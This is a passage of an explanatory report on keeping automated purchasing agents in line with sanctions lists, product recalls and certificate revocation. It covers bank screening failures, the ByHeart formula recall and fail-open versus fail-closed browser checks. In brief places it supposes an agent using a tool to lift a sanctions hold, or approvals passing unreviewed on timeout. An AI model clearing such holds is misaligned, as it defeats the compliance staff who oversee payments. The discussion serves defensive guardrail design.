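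OFSI accepted that the original fault was outside Vanquis's control but held the bank responsible for failing to cover for the staff it moved. It also counted the advance warning against the bank. Software couldn't match customers to the new names until the bank had them, but the warning gave the bank time to keep a reviewer free the next morning, or to put a hold on every account that matched one of that day's new names.

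The bank had considered its process adequate because it offered credit cards only to UK residents and so assumed its sanctions risk was low. That reasoning is weak for counter-terrorism sanctions, which can apply to UK residents. OFSI also pointed out that in such cases even a small sum may directly finance terrorism, so the £208.99 is a poor measure of how serious the lapse was.

### Customers who only share a name

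Wise told OFSI that it left cards active because a high proportion of its sanctions alerts were false, and because it had a regulatory duty to treat customers fairly as well as a legal duty to comply with sanctions. A person whose card is blocked without warning may be unable to buy food or travel home, and a small business may be unable to pay for supplies.

OFSI called the policy inappropriate and assessed the breach as moderately severe despite the small sum, but it published a report on Wise instead of fining it. It wrote that companies that identify a sanctions risk should respond by "promptly restricting all forms of access to funds". Wise now blocks the account and all its cards as soon as the software finds a possible match, and its specialists work at weekends.

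OFSI's report contains no estimate of how many innocent customers such a policy affects. The number is probably large, because real matches are rare. According to the FCA, hardly any of the firms that rescreen their customers had found a real match among them, and 98 percent had found none in the payments they had screened since 2022.

Starling's rescreening allows a rough calculation. Its 48,000 alerts came to between 15 and 16 for each of the 3,088 people on the list. Suppose a government designates 50 people one morning and a bank of Starling's size screens all its customers against the new names:

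50 × 48,000 / 3,088 ≈ 780 alerts

Even if one of the 50 is a customer, an automatic hold would lock about 779 innocent people out of their accounts. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because common names produce far more false matches than rare ones.

The harm also depends on how long each hold lasts. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, 780 alerts take 130 hours, or about four working days for a team of four. An innocent customer whose payment is held then waits about two working days on average. If payments go through during the check, a designated customer has the same time to empty the account. Hiring more analysts shortens both periods.

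A bank can reduce holds by comparing more than names. For example, it might block an account immediately if both the name and date of birth match, and leave accounts with weaker matches open while a reviewer checks them. But the FCA found customer records in which the date of birth was missing or a placeholder. A rule that treats a placeholder as a different date of birth would leave a designated person's account open, so the rule should treat placeholders as missing dates.

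Better name matching also helps. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared language models with the usual method, fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of text are. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with an identical string, a plausible variant, a similar but different string and an unrelated one. Four large language models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more true matches.

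If that improvement carried over to the bank's 780 alerts, about 62 would remain, and the four analysts could clear them in under three hours. Fewer customers would face a hold, and each hold would be shorter. But the study left out the names of individuals, the kind that caused the alerts at Wise and Vanquis. The test also used single pairs of strings instead of a full list, and OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write the difficult pairs. No comparison of names can distinguish two people who have the same name.

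The language models took nearly half a second for each comparison, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds for all 400 comparisons in a speed test. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using faster methods for clear cases and a language model only for uncertain ones, which cut the average time by 45 percent without losing accuracy. The language models' delay adds up when a bank compares millions of names, but it matters little for an alert that would otherwise wait a day for an analyst.

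Automatic holds would disrupt the food distributor much less than they disrupt a bank. At Starling's rate of one alert for every 73 customers, a first screening of 300 suppliers would produce about four alerts. After that, about one in 15 batches of 50 new designations would produce a false match. Company names may produce false matches at a different rate from personal names, but one person should still be able to handle the alerts. The distributor can screen a supplier when the invoice arrives as well as just before payment. With 30 days to pay, staff can usually resolve a false match before the supplier notices any delay.

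### What happens when the queue grows

Governments designate people in batches, so the queue of alerts is longest when newly designated customers are most likely to be moving their money. In August 2026 OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4,732,830.58 for breaches that mostly took place between February and November 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. OFSI found that the volume of new designations had significantly strained the bank's alert handling, and that delays in reviewing and escalating alerts appeared to have contributed to the breaches.

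Payoneer, an online payments company based in New York, automatically released flagged payments without review when backlogs built up, according to OFAC (2021). This was one of four weaknesses that led to 2,220 apparent violations worth about $794,000. OFAC doesn't say how many resulted from the automatic release. Only 19 involved parties on the SDN list, and the others involved places under sanctions, such as Iran and Crimea. Payoneer paid $1,385,901.40 to settle the case and changed its system to keep flagged payments on hold during a backlog.

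A rule like Payoneer's is easy to overlook because the system holds payments correctly except under load. A test with a single listed name would miss the problem unless the tester also filled the queue. Many approval systems for agents have a similar setting for requests that nobody answers in time. If it is set to "approve", requests go through unreviewed whenever the reviewers are busy or asleep.

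Another response is to review faster, which causes its own mistakes. At a wholesale bank in the FCA's review, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation step. The bank then processed salary payments connected with ships whose owner was under sanctions. Comsure, a compliance consultancy, quotes an earlier FCA finding that oversensitive screening puts more strain on busy teams and raises the risk of errors. False matches therefore harm innocent customers and also make tired analysts more likely to dismiss a true match.

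### Who can lift a hold

In a second American Express case, a hold failed after the company had imposed it. In May 2018 OFAC designated Walter Alexander Del Nogal Marquez, who had an extra card on another person's account. A few days later American Express's software raised a "high confidence" alert that matched his name, date of birth and Venezuelan identity number. According to OFAC (2022), an analyst closed the alert by mistake, without the second review that the company's procedures required for such alerts.

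Another analyst found the connection on 26 June while investigating a news report for a money-laundering check. The next day American Express suspended the cards, but the employee who entered the suspension didn't record that it concerned sanctions. When the main account holder telephoned on 28 June to ask about the account, a customer service employee lifted the suspension. The money-laundering team noticed on 29 June and ordered a new one, but the staff carrying out the order used the wrong code. After customer service lifted the suspension, American Express processed seven more transactions and then closed the account on 6 July. In all, it had processed 214 transactions worth $155,189.42 since the designation, and it paid $430,500 to settle.

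The analyst's mistake accounted for most of the 214 transactions, since only seven came after the suspension was lifted. But the later errors are more relevant to an agent. The customer service employee saw a suspension with no reason given and a customer who wanted it removed, and did what the job normally requires. An agent in the same position, with a task to finish and a tool that clears suspensions, could easily do the same.

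American Express introduced a separate suspension code for sanctions, which nobody can remove without approval from its sanctions team. It also built software that notifies compliance managers when somebody closes a high-confidence alert without a second review. Similarly, a guardrail for a purchasing agent should store the reason for each hold and let only the people responsible for sanctions release it, through a login that the agent doesn't have.

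## Recalled infant formula that stayed on sale

A bank can freeze money in its own accounts once it finds a match. Recalled goods are harder to stop because they are already in shops, warehouses and kitchens by the time of the recall.

On 7 November 2025 the FDA told ByHeart, an American maker of infant formula, about an estimated 83 cases of infant botulism since August. Thirteen of the babies had received ByHeart's formula. In this rare illness, bacterial spores grow in a baby's gut and produce a toxin that can stop the baby breathing. The next day ByHeart (2025) recalled two batches and announced that the recall affected no others. On 11 November it extended the recall to all its formula. Laboratory tests later found the bacterium in an unopened can from a third batch, according to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025). During the three days before the recall was extended,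 an AI agent with a current copy of the recall notice could still have bought formula from that contaminated batch.

The FDA eventually counted 48 confirmed or probable cases in 17 states. All 48 babies went to hospital, and none died.

Some shops kept selling or displaying the formula after both notices. The FDA sent warning letters to four large retailers on 12 December. In an open letter to the food industry three days later, the FDA (2025) reported that inspectors had made more than 4,000 checks and found recalled formula at more than 175 locations in 36 states, or in about 4 percent of the checks. ByHeart had said that nearly 12,000 shops sold its formula, so if the inspected shops were typical, about 500 had it on the shelf. This estimate is rough because inspectors may have visited some shops twice or gone first to those where they expected to find the formula.

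The table shows the FDA's findings and the retailers' replies, as reported by CBS News in *FDA warns 4 major retailers about failure to quickly stop sales* (2025) and States Newsroom in *Major retailers slow to remove recalled infant formula from shelves, FDA says* (2025).

| Retailer | States | Formula on shelves | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 21 | 12–26 November | It sold none after blocking its cash registers |
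| Target | 20 | 12–20 November | It told the FDA of a block on sales; no immediate comment to reporters |
| Albertsons | 11 | 12–19 November | It has removed the formula from its shelves |
| Kroger | 10 | 12–19 November | No immediate comment to reporters |

The FDA blacked out the number of shops in the published letters, so outsiders can't compare how well the four companies did. Walmart's longer list of states may only reflect its size.

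Walmart's reply is compatible with the FDA's findings because the warning letter, FDA's *Walmart, Inc* (2025), concerns formula on shelves, and Walmart was talking about sales. If the registers blocked the sale, a customer could pick up a can but not buy it. The FDA still wanted evidence that the retailers had corrected their procedures. None of the four had sent any, despite repeated emails, according to Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025).

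An outdated list at head office doesn't explain these failures. Kroger, for example, had notice of the first recall on 8 November and written notice of the second on 11 November, according to FDA's *The Kroger Company* (2025). Some of its shop staff told inspectors they didn't know about the recall or were unsure which lots it covered. Others said they had removed only part of the stock or had shelved deliveries that arrived after the notice. From 11 November the recall covered every lot, so the employees who were unsure about lots were probably still working from the first notice.

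The late deliveries show that clearing the shelves once is not enough. The FDA also found that several shops put returned cans back on sale. A shop therefore has to check everything that comes in after the recall, including returns.

The FDA's statements about when the formula left the shelves are inconsistent. In its press release of 15 December, the FDA reported that recalled formula had stayed on shelves for over three weeks in one case, or until at least 29 November. It also said there that it had received no reports of formula on shelves since 26 November. Yet on 23 January 2026 the FDA wrote that it was still receiving such reports.

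### The can that Target's block did not stop

On 17 November an FDA investigator noted that a Target shop in New Hampshire had sold a recalled can the day before. Two days later, Target told the FDA that it had put an "electronic block" on the sales code for the cans when the recall began. Both facts come from the FDA's warning letter to Target, number 720399, as summarised in a law firm's blog post, Make Food Safe's *Retailers Who Left ByHeart Formula on Store Shelves After Recall* (2025). States Newsroom reports that the block began on 11 November and also covered the single-serve packs.

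The letter thus shows that the shop sold the can after the date Target gave for the block, but not why. There is no explanation in these accounts, the Star Tribune report or the long excerpts in *Target, Walmart, Kroger and Albertson* (2025), a blog post by food-safety lawyer Bill Marler.

Several faults could explain the sale. The block may not have reached that shop's registers, or a register may have lost its connection and used an old copy of the data. A cashier may have overridden the block or entered the sale by hand. The block may also have left out the can's code. Each fault needs a different repair. Target could have looked for the fault by scanning a recalled can at a register in every shop, much as the FCA submits listed names to test a bank's screening.

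In Arkansas, state inspectors found the single-serve packs on a Target shelf on 20 November under a "Sale!" sign. The sign offered $2 off from 16 to 22 November, according to the passage that Bill Marler quotes. Somebody had probably scheduled the promotion before the recall, and nobody cancelled it. If an online shop left such a discount in its data, an agent looking for the cheapest formula would be more likely to choose the recalled one.

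### How recall data differ from a sanctions list

Unlike a sanctions entry, which requires companies to stop dealing with a party altogether, a recall entry covers only certain goods. The seller is still a lawful business, and other batches of the same product may be safe. The entry can also expand to cover more goods within days, as ByHeart's did.

Several agencies publish recall warnings, and they don't update them at the same time. The federal notice, CDC's *Infant Botulism Outbreak Linked to Infant Formula, November 2025* (2025), covers every lot and size. But on 12 November, a day after the full recall, Yavapai County in Arizona published *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), which named only the two original lots. A guardrail that relied on the most recently published notice would have used the county's and cleared cans from all other lots. When notices disagree, it is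 safer to apply the widest one until the manufacturer or the responsible agency narrows it.

Steven Mandernach, who heads the Association of Food and Drug Officials, told reporters that the FDA was slow to inform state and local agencies. CBS News reported that the FDA didn't fully share its product lists with them until 14 November. Waiting for the FDA to classify the recall would have added to the delay. The California Department of Public Health's *ByHeart, Inc. Expands Recall of Infant Formula Due to Possible Health Risk* (2025) lists the recall class as "N/A", probably because the FDA had not yet assigned one.

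Even the product code varied between notices. A standard American retail barcode has 12 digits. ByHeart's first notice gave the can's code as 5004496800, which has 10. The notice of 11 November gave 85004496800, which has 11, and California used the same code. On 19 November ByHeart replaced its notice and went back to the 10-digit code.

The 11-digit version appears to lack only the final check digit, which the standard formula calculates from the other digits. Here that digit is 8, so a scanner would read 850044968008. Software that required an exact match would not match this number to either printed version. A guardrail can avoid this by comparing only the ten digits that all the versions share. Lot numbers have the same problem, since the county wrote 206VABP/251261P2 for the batch that ByHeart called 251261P2.

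### What a shopping agent would have to match, and when

Suppose a parent asks a shopping agent to order infant formula. The agent can usually get the product code from the listing, but a multipack may have its own code. ByHeart sold a two-pack on the Sam's Club website, while its recall notices gave codes only for the can and the single-serve packs. The agent should therefore also compare the brand and product name with those in the recall notices.

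The lot number is harder to check, because ByHeart prints it on the bottom of the can and an online listing normally covers every can in the warehouse. Between 8 and 11 November, the agent could have asked the seller for the lot number or treated all ByHeart formula as recalled. Refusing the whole brand does little harm when the parent can use another one. ByHeart made only about 1 percent of the infant formula sold in the United States, and the FDA expected no shortage. Refusing the brand would also have protected the parent from the third batch.

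The agent also needs to record the seller, partly because the seller may have to pay the refund. Yu and Benadjaoud (2025), in *FDA sends warning to major retailers including Target, Walmart*, reported that ByHeart offered refunds for purchases made on its own website since 1 August and referred other customers to their retailers.

What the agent can match, and what a match can still prevent, changes as the purchase proceeds.

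| Stage | Available details | What a match can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Product name and code, often the seller | Keep the product off the agent's list of suggestions |
| Order | Product name, code and seller, rarely the lot | Stop the purchase |
| Dispatch | The lot, if the warehouse reads it | Stop the parcel |
| After delivery | The lot, if the buyer reads it | Stop the buyer from using the product |

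Suppose the agent orders a can from the third batch on 10 November. It reads the current notice, and the seller confirms that the can is from neither recalled batch. The check gives the correct answer, but ByHeart widens the recall to include the can the next day. A fresher copy of the notice could not have helped, because the can had not yet been recalled. A second check at dispatch can stop the parcel if it is still in the warehouse on 11 November; otherwise, somebody has to tell the parent.

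The period after the order is often the longest. Suppose the seller ships the can one day after the order, delivery takes two more days, and the baby finishes the formula in another ten. If a recall comes at a random time during those 13 days, a check at shipping will catch it 8 percent of the time. Adding a check on delivery raises this to 23 percent. In the other 77 percent of cases, the recall comes while the formula is in use, when only a later notice can protect the baby. For a car seat that a family uses for years, almost every recall would come after delivery.

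An agent that ends its work when the parcel arrives can't send that notice. Something has to keep the purchase record and compare it with every new or widened recall, much as MidFirst rescreens its customers whenever the sanctions list changes. The record should be kept even after the formula is gone, because symptoms of infant botulism can take several weeks to appear and parents still need to watch for them.

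The advice to buyers can also change. On 8 and 11 November, ByHeart told customers to dispose of the formula. From 19 November, it told them to photograph or write down the details on the package, label it "DO NOT USE" and keep it for 30 days, because a health department might want to test it if the baby fell ill. An agent that passed on only the first notice would have told parents to throw away a possible test sample.

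The CDC gave similar instructions in June 2026, when Nara Organics recalled a formula sold at Target and online after three babies developed infant botulism, according to Fortune's *FDA recalls Nara Organics baby formula after infant botulism cases* (2026). The agency asked people with an opened can to record the lot number and use-by date. If an agent asks for a photograph of those details on delivery, it can later tell the buyer whether a partial recall covers that can.

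Purchase records can also identify buyers the manufacturer doesn't know about. According to the FDA, ByHeart said it distributed its formula only in the United States, but Amazon's customer records showed that small amounts had gone to 21 other countries and territories. An agent buying for a parent in Japan would need to follow American recalls as well as Japanese ones.

### Tests of AI shopping assistants

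No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often AI shopping assistants recommend recalled products or whether they consult recall databases. One of the closest studies, *ShoppingComp* (2025), tested whether models noticed and warned about hazards that experts had hidden in shopping questions. A model may recognise such hazards from general knowledge, without looking up any recall.

Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026) gives some evidence of how often AI agents mismatch products. The company, which sells product-classification data, took five assistants through five steps for each of 100 products, from a first question to checkout. The most common error was choosing the wrong variant, such as a different size or formulation. This happened 234 times, or about once in every 11 steps. An agent that makes this mistake may check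 the wrong product against a recall notice. The test used models that were current in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

*RealWorldShop* (2026) describes a research agent with guards that run during the conversation. They are meant to stop the agent from making recommendations based on outdated information and from making unsupported claims about specific product codes. A recall lookup would fit among these guards.

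Consumer groups have found AI assistants recommending products that the groups consider unsafe. For *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, Morgan asked the free version of ChatGPT, on behalf of the British group Which?, to recommend products in 20 categories. One suggestion was a child car seat that had done so badly in Which?'s own crash tests that the group had issued a safety alert. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, by the Australian group CHOICE, reports that Meta AI recommended a portable cot with a mattress that CHOICE judged too soft. But the car seat had passed the legally required tests, and CHOICE had applied a voluntary standard stricter than the mandatory one, so an official recall register would probably have listed neither product.

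## Revoked web certificates and checks that cannot reach the source

Web browsers also rely on lists that somebody else keeps. Before a browser opens a secure page, it must check in a fraction of a second whether the site's certificate, which proves its identity, is still valid. Engineers have argued for well over a decade about what the browser should do when it can't complete this check, so the arguments for failing open and failing closed are more developed here than in banking or retail.

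### What a certificate proves and how a browser learns of its revocation

A web certificate is a file that ties a domain name to a public key. The site keeps the matching private key secret, and the browser checks that the server holds it, so a copy of the certificate alone is not enough to impersonate the site. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The certificate also contains an expiry date.

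Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until its certificate expires, unless the certificate authority (CA) revokes the certificate and browsers detect the revocation. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug let attackers steal private keys from many servers. CAs revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the week after the bug became public (Mutton, 2014, *Certificate revocation*). CAs also revoke certificates that they issued by mistake or that a site has replaced.

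Revocation doesn't change the certificate, so a thief's copy still has a valid signature and a future expiry date. The browser needs another source to find out that the certificate was revoked.

The older source is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a CA's signed list of the serial numbers of its revoked, unexpired certificates. For *Revocation*, Huston (2026) downloaded a CRL with 1,562 entries from Let's Encrypt, the CA that issues the most certificates. Let's Encrypt had issued the list on 22 April 2026, and it remained valid until 1 May, so software that kept it for the full nine days would miss every revocation during that time.

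With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead queries the CA about a single certificate and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means only that the CA has no revocation on record for that serial number, and doesn't confirm that the CA issued the certificate.

An OCSP answer can also be days old, because the CA may prepare it in advance and reuse it until it expires. One that Huston obtained in 2022 was valid for seven days. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt's delivery network handled more than 140,000 queries a second at its busiest in 2025, while Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000. Stored copies therefore seem to have answered about nine queries in ten.

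### Why failing open protects least during an attack

Adam Langley, a Google engineer, tested what browsers did when revocation checks failed. For *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, he sent browser traffic through a program that let secure pages load but returned an error to every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 opened the page without warning. Firefox 3.6 also opened it and only removed an extra identity badge, a change Langley didn't notice at first. Chrome 12 showed a small warning that he expected many people to ignore.

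An attacker can often cause a revocation query to fail, and a browser that fails open will then accept a revoked certificate. If only 1 percent of queries failed, all for ordinary reasons such as a poor connection, the browser would still reject a revoked certificate 99 percent of the time. Langley gave the full argument in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014), where he considered each place from which an attacker might operate.

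To misuse a stolen key, the attacker has to intercept traffic between the user and the site, because otherwise the browser connects to the real server. This is easiest to do near the user, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi network in a café. All the user's traffic then passes through the attacker's equipment, including the query to the CA. The attacker discards the query, and a browser that fails open accepts the revoked certificate when it gets no answer. A government that controls the cables into a country can do the same to everyone in it.

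An attacker who is near the site's servers, or who has tricked a domain registrar into redirecting the site's name, may be unable to block the revocation query. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would probably work in such cases, but by 2014 he had found two ways around it. The attacker can save a "good" answer before the revocation and send it with the certificate. The saved answer usually stays valid for longer than the owner takes to notice and reverse the redirection. An attacker who controls the site can also pass a CA's ownership check, and so get a new certificate from a different CA after each revocation.

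In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared failing open, or accepting a certificate when the revocation check gets no answer, to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Online revocation checks also slowed down browsing and told the certificate authority which sites people visited. Google turned them off in Chrome for most certificates.

The argument is weaker when the attacker doesn't need to intercept anything. Mutton gives the example of a CA revoking the certificate of a deceptive site such as paypol.com. Victims go to the site themselves, and its owner has no control over their connection to the CA, so even a browser that fails open will usually detect the revocation. Langley makes a similar exception for signed programs. Someone who emails a malicious program can reach victims anywhere, but would need control of each victim's network to block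 the check on its signature.

The risk therefore depends on whether the person who would benefit from a missed revocation can make the lookup fail. A supplier under sanctions normally can't interfere with the food distributor's connection to the treasury, so most timeouts there will be accidents. But the supplier might be able to cause one by sending hundreds of invoices at once, much as repeated attempts overloaded the screening engine at American Express. The supplier would have even more control if the guardrail took the status service's address from a document the supplier had sent.

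### Why browsers did not fail closed

Langley also opposed failing closed. Hotels and airports often make guests log in on a web page before using the internet. The page usually uses HTTPS, so the browser needs to check its certificate, but the network blocks the CA's server until the guest has logged in. A browser that failed closed would never get past this page. A purchasing agent could get stuck in the same way. If the distributor's subscription to its sanctions data expired, the guardrail might block the renewal payment because it could no longer screen the data vendor.

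A strict browser would also block many legitimate sites. Sullivan, in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, warns that frequent false alarms teach people to click through security warnings. The browser would then in effect fail open, because users would load the blocked sites anyway with an extra click.

The CA's server would also become a single point of failure for every site that uses its certificates. Langley imagined a large CA corrupting its revocation database and taking six hours to rebuild it, during which large parts of the web would be unavailable. Attackers could shut down thousands of sites by flooding one status server with traffic. CAs would have to pay for defences against such attacks, and Langley doubted that they could afford them.

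Failing open had allowed the status servers to become unreliable. Cloudflare, the internet company where Sullivan worked, found many faults when it began collecting OCSP answers on a large scale. At one CA, about one query in six failed because some of its servers returned an error every time. Another CA issued answers that lasted an hour and replaced each one only as it expired, so nobody could be sure of always having a valid answer. Some CAs had outages of several days that did not affect the sites using their certificates. In 2020, the security researcher Scott Helme blocked all revocation checks on a home network, and everything kept working.

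Users would have complained about these faults if browsers had failed closed, which is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder saw in denying access by default. But a sudden switch would have blocked one page in six for customers of the first CA. Counting the failures before enforcing anything is safer. Chrome's Expect-Staple feature, which Scott Helme describes, reported missing status answers to a site's operator but still let the page load. A distributor could similarly run a new guardrail for a month in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

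### The day Apple's server slowed down

On 12 November 2020, apps on Macs around the world took minutes to open or wouldn't open at all. When an app opens, macOS may use OCSP to check whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. If the Mac is offline, the check fails open and the app starts normally. The developer Jeff Johnson traced the trouble to the server that answers these queries and found that apps opened again if the user disconnected from the internet or blocked that server. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) collects this and other accounts from the time.

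Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple's CDN* (2020) says that Macs could reach the server but it didn't respond. The security researcher Jacopo Jannone reported that it did respond, but extremely slowly. Either way, macOS had no connection error to trigger the fallback, so it kept waiting.

The trouble began on the day Apple released a new version of macOS, and many people blamed the load from downloads. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*, Apple instead blamed a server misconfiguration that had stopped Macs from storing OCSP answers, and said a separate misconfiguration in its delivery network had made things worse. Macs that could normally have reused an earlier answer presumably had to request a new one. Apple fixed the fault on its own servers within a few hours, according to 9to5Mac's *Recent server outage reveals potential Mac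 privacy concerns*.

A guardrail therefore needs a time limit for each lookup, because it can neither fail open nor fail closed while it is still waiting. If a task involves 30 checks and each can wait 60 seconds, a slow server can add half an hour. A three-second limit cuts this to at most 90 seconds.

A very short time limit also causes problems, because it discards answers that are slow to arrive. In 2012 Langley put the median time for a successful OCSP query at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second, because some answers took far longer than most. A limit of 300 milliseconds would have discarded about half of the successful answers. With a limit that short, a guardrail that failed closed would refuse many legitimate payments, while one that failed open would let them through unchecked.

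After the incident, Apple seems to have increased how long Macs store an answer from five minutes to half a day, according to Johnson. This makes a slow server less of a problem, but a Mac can now accept a malicious developer's certificate for up to half a day after Apple revokes it. Longer storage would also have changed the effects of a mistake a few weeks earlier, when Apple accidentally revoked a certificate belonging to HP and HP's printer software stopped working on many Macs. Some Macs would have kept a "good" answer through the mistake, while others might have kept the "revoked" answer after Apple corrected it.

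Apple also promised "strong protections against server failure" within a year. Nine months later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no announcement of these protections, though there seemed to have been no further outages.

### Checking without a live query

A browser can avoid querying the CA if it gets the status information in advance or from the site itself. The table compares four ways to do this. Its figures come from Sullivan for stapling, Mozilla's *CRLite* for the two pushed lists, and Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* for short-lived certificates.

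| Method | What the browser relies on | How long a revoked certificate may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Stapling, if the browser requires it | A signed OCSP answer that the site sends with its certificate | About 7 days |
| CRLSets (Chrome) | A selected list that Google sends out daily | About a day if the list includes it, otherwise until it expires |
| CRLite (Firefox) | A compressed list of all known revocations, updated every 12 hours | About 12 hours, plus the time to publish and collect the revocation |
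| Six-day certificates | The expiry date | Up to 160 hours |

With stapling, the site rather than the browser fetches the OCSP answer. The site can request a new answer well before the old one expires and try again if the CA's server is down. Cloudflare attached a valid answer to more than 99.9 percent of connections. But a thief using a stolen key can leave the answer out, and a browser that fails open will still accept the certificate.

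A CA can prevent this by adding a "must-staple" flag to the certificate, which requires the browser to reject the certificate if no answer comes with it. The thief can't remove the flag without invalidating the CA's signature. But the thief could still present an answer saved before the revocation, as both Langley and Mutton point out, so Sullivan's statement that an attacker would be unable to get an answer clearing the revoked certificate is true only of new answers. Must-staple therefore limits the misuse to about a week.

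The same method could work for a supplier's food-safety certificate. The supplier would attach a recent signed confirmation from the certifying body to each invoice, and the distributor's guardrail would reject invoices without one.

Pushed lists are harder to block than live queries. An attacker can defeat a live query by blocking it for a few seconds during the attack. Langley explained in 2012 that defeating a pushed list requires blocking every update from the moment of revocation. A laptop that received the updated list at home is therefore still protected on a fake café Wi-Fi network.

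The full set of CRLs is too large for every browser to download each day. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, counted about 3,000 active CRLs totaling 300 megabytes. Google kept CRLSets small by selecting the most important revocations. According to Mozilla, recent sets took up 600 kilobytes and contained about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or roughly 1 percent. Mozilla competes with Google, but Langley had also acknowledged that the sets were incomplete.

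Google's selection would do little harm if the other 99 percent of revocations were routine replacements. In 2012 Langley expected CAs to help tell these apart from revocations due to theft, but in 2014 he wrote that they mostly hadn't. Mozilla found that about half of all revocations had no stated reason and that the reasons given for the others were often ambiguous, so it concluded that a browser has to check them all.

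CRLite does this with an average of 300 kilobytes of data a day. It uses filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. A simple filter recognises every revoked certificate but also flags some good ones by mistake. Public logs record the certificates that CAs issue, so Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and add a second filter to correct them. A bank can't correct its sanctions alerts this way, because names aren't unique the way certificate serial numbers are.

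Local checks are also faster. As the share of revocation checks that Firefox made with CRLite rose from zero to 80 percent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

### Who should set the freshness limit

A certificate authority that publishes its list of revoked certificates once a week decides, in effect, that week-old information is good enough for everyone. The MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that whoever accepts the certificate should make this decision, because they run the risk if the certificate is no longer good. His example was an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room, which might require proof of employment no more than a day old. A weekly list can't meet that requirement, however often the badge-checker downloads it.

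Rivest also wanted the certificate's holder to fetch the proof. An employee with an old certificate would have to get a new one before opening the door, and someone the company had just fired couldn't get one. His reason was efficiency, not security, because a busy server wouldn't have to look up everybody's status.

He also proposed that certificates carry two end dates. The issuer would guarantee the certificate until the first date and only expect it to remain good until the second. Between the two dates, a careful acceptor could ask for a newer certificate. For example, the distributor might accept a supplier's certificate in this period for a $50 order but insist on a guaranteed one for a $50,000 order.

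McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, replied that Rivest's case depended on assumptions about how people use certificates, and that CRLs are the most efficient method in some settings. According to Li and Feigenbaum's *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, McDaniel and Rubin also disputed who bears the risk. On this view, the real shop has more at stake than the shopper whose browser accepts the certificate, because a shopper who sends a credit card number to a fake shop has only limited liability, while the real shop may lose its reputation.

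Li and Feigenbaum answer that one more fraud does little more harm to a shop that has already lost its key, and that shoppers also send more valuable information, such as bank PINs. They add that neither the shop nor the CA can enforce a freshness limit when the browser decides. An insurer that covers the shopper's losses can set a limit and demand proof afterwards that the shopper followed it, but only the acceptor can apply it at the time.

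McDaniel and Rubin's example shows that the acceptor doesn't always bear the loss. Rivest's reasoning holds for sanctions, because the distributor is liable for a forbidden payment even if its list was out of date. But the bank may bear much of the loss if the agent's payment card is stolen, so it has good reason to set its own limit. The "ttl" value in Looker's draft standard lets an issuer set that limit, and the distributor can still choose a stricter one.

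Li and Feigenbaum express the acceptor's test as a formula. If the acceptor acts at time t with a freshness limit of d, the issuer must have last confirmed the certificate at a time f such that:

f ≥ t − d

With a 24-hour limit, the distributor's sanctions file fails this test because f is when the vendor collected the file, not when it was downloaded. The acceptor also can't reliably enforce a limit shorter than the source's publishing interval. If a CA issues a list once a week, a one-day limit will reject every certificate on most days.

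They also recommend checking past decisions whenever a new list arrives, to find certificates that the acceptor trusted after they were revoked. The distributor could likewise rescreen every payment made since its previous download. Rescreening wouldn't recover the money, but it would let the distributor report any prohibited payment promptly. Prompt reporting helped reduce Deutsche Bank's penalty.

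### Shorter lifetimes and the end of live queries

Rivest considered a newly issued certificate the simplest proof that the old one was still good. In 2011 Langley proposed applying this idea to the web, with certificates that last a few days and renew automatically. The certificate authority would revoke a certificate by no longer renewing it. Issuers of access tokens, which let software use an account, often rely on short lifetimes too.

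This is a form of failing closed, because the browser rejects the certificate once it expires. But if a site renews its certificate a few days early, a six-hour outage at the CA can pass without visitors noticing.

Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours. Site operators have to request them, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. If a thief steals the key at a random point in the certificate's life and browsers never learn of the revocation, the thief can use the key for 80 hours on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day certificate.

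The maximum lifetimes of other certificates are also getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, set out a reduction from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to DigiCert, a large CA.

Huston doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 will help much, because attackers now do their damage within minutes. The MidFirst case supports this, since nearly all the money moved on the first afternoon. But an attacker with a stolen key can deceive new visitors every day until the certificate stops working, whereas a bank account is soon empty. A shorter lifetime therefore prevents later attacks, even if it comes too late for the first victims.

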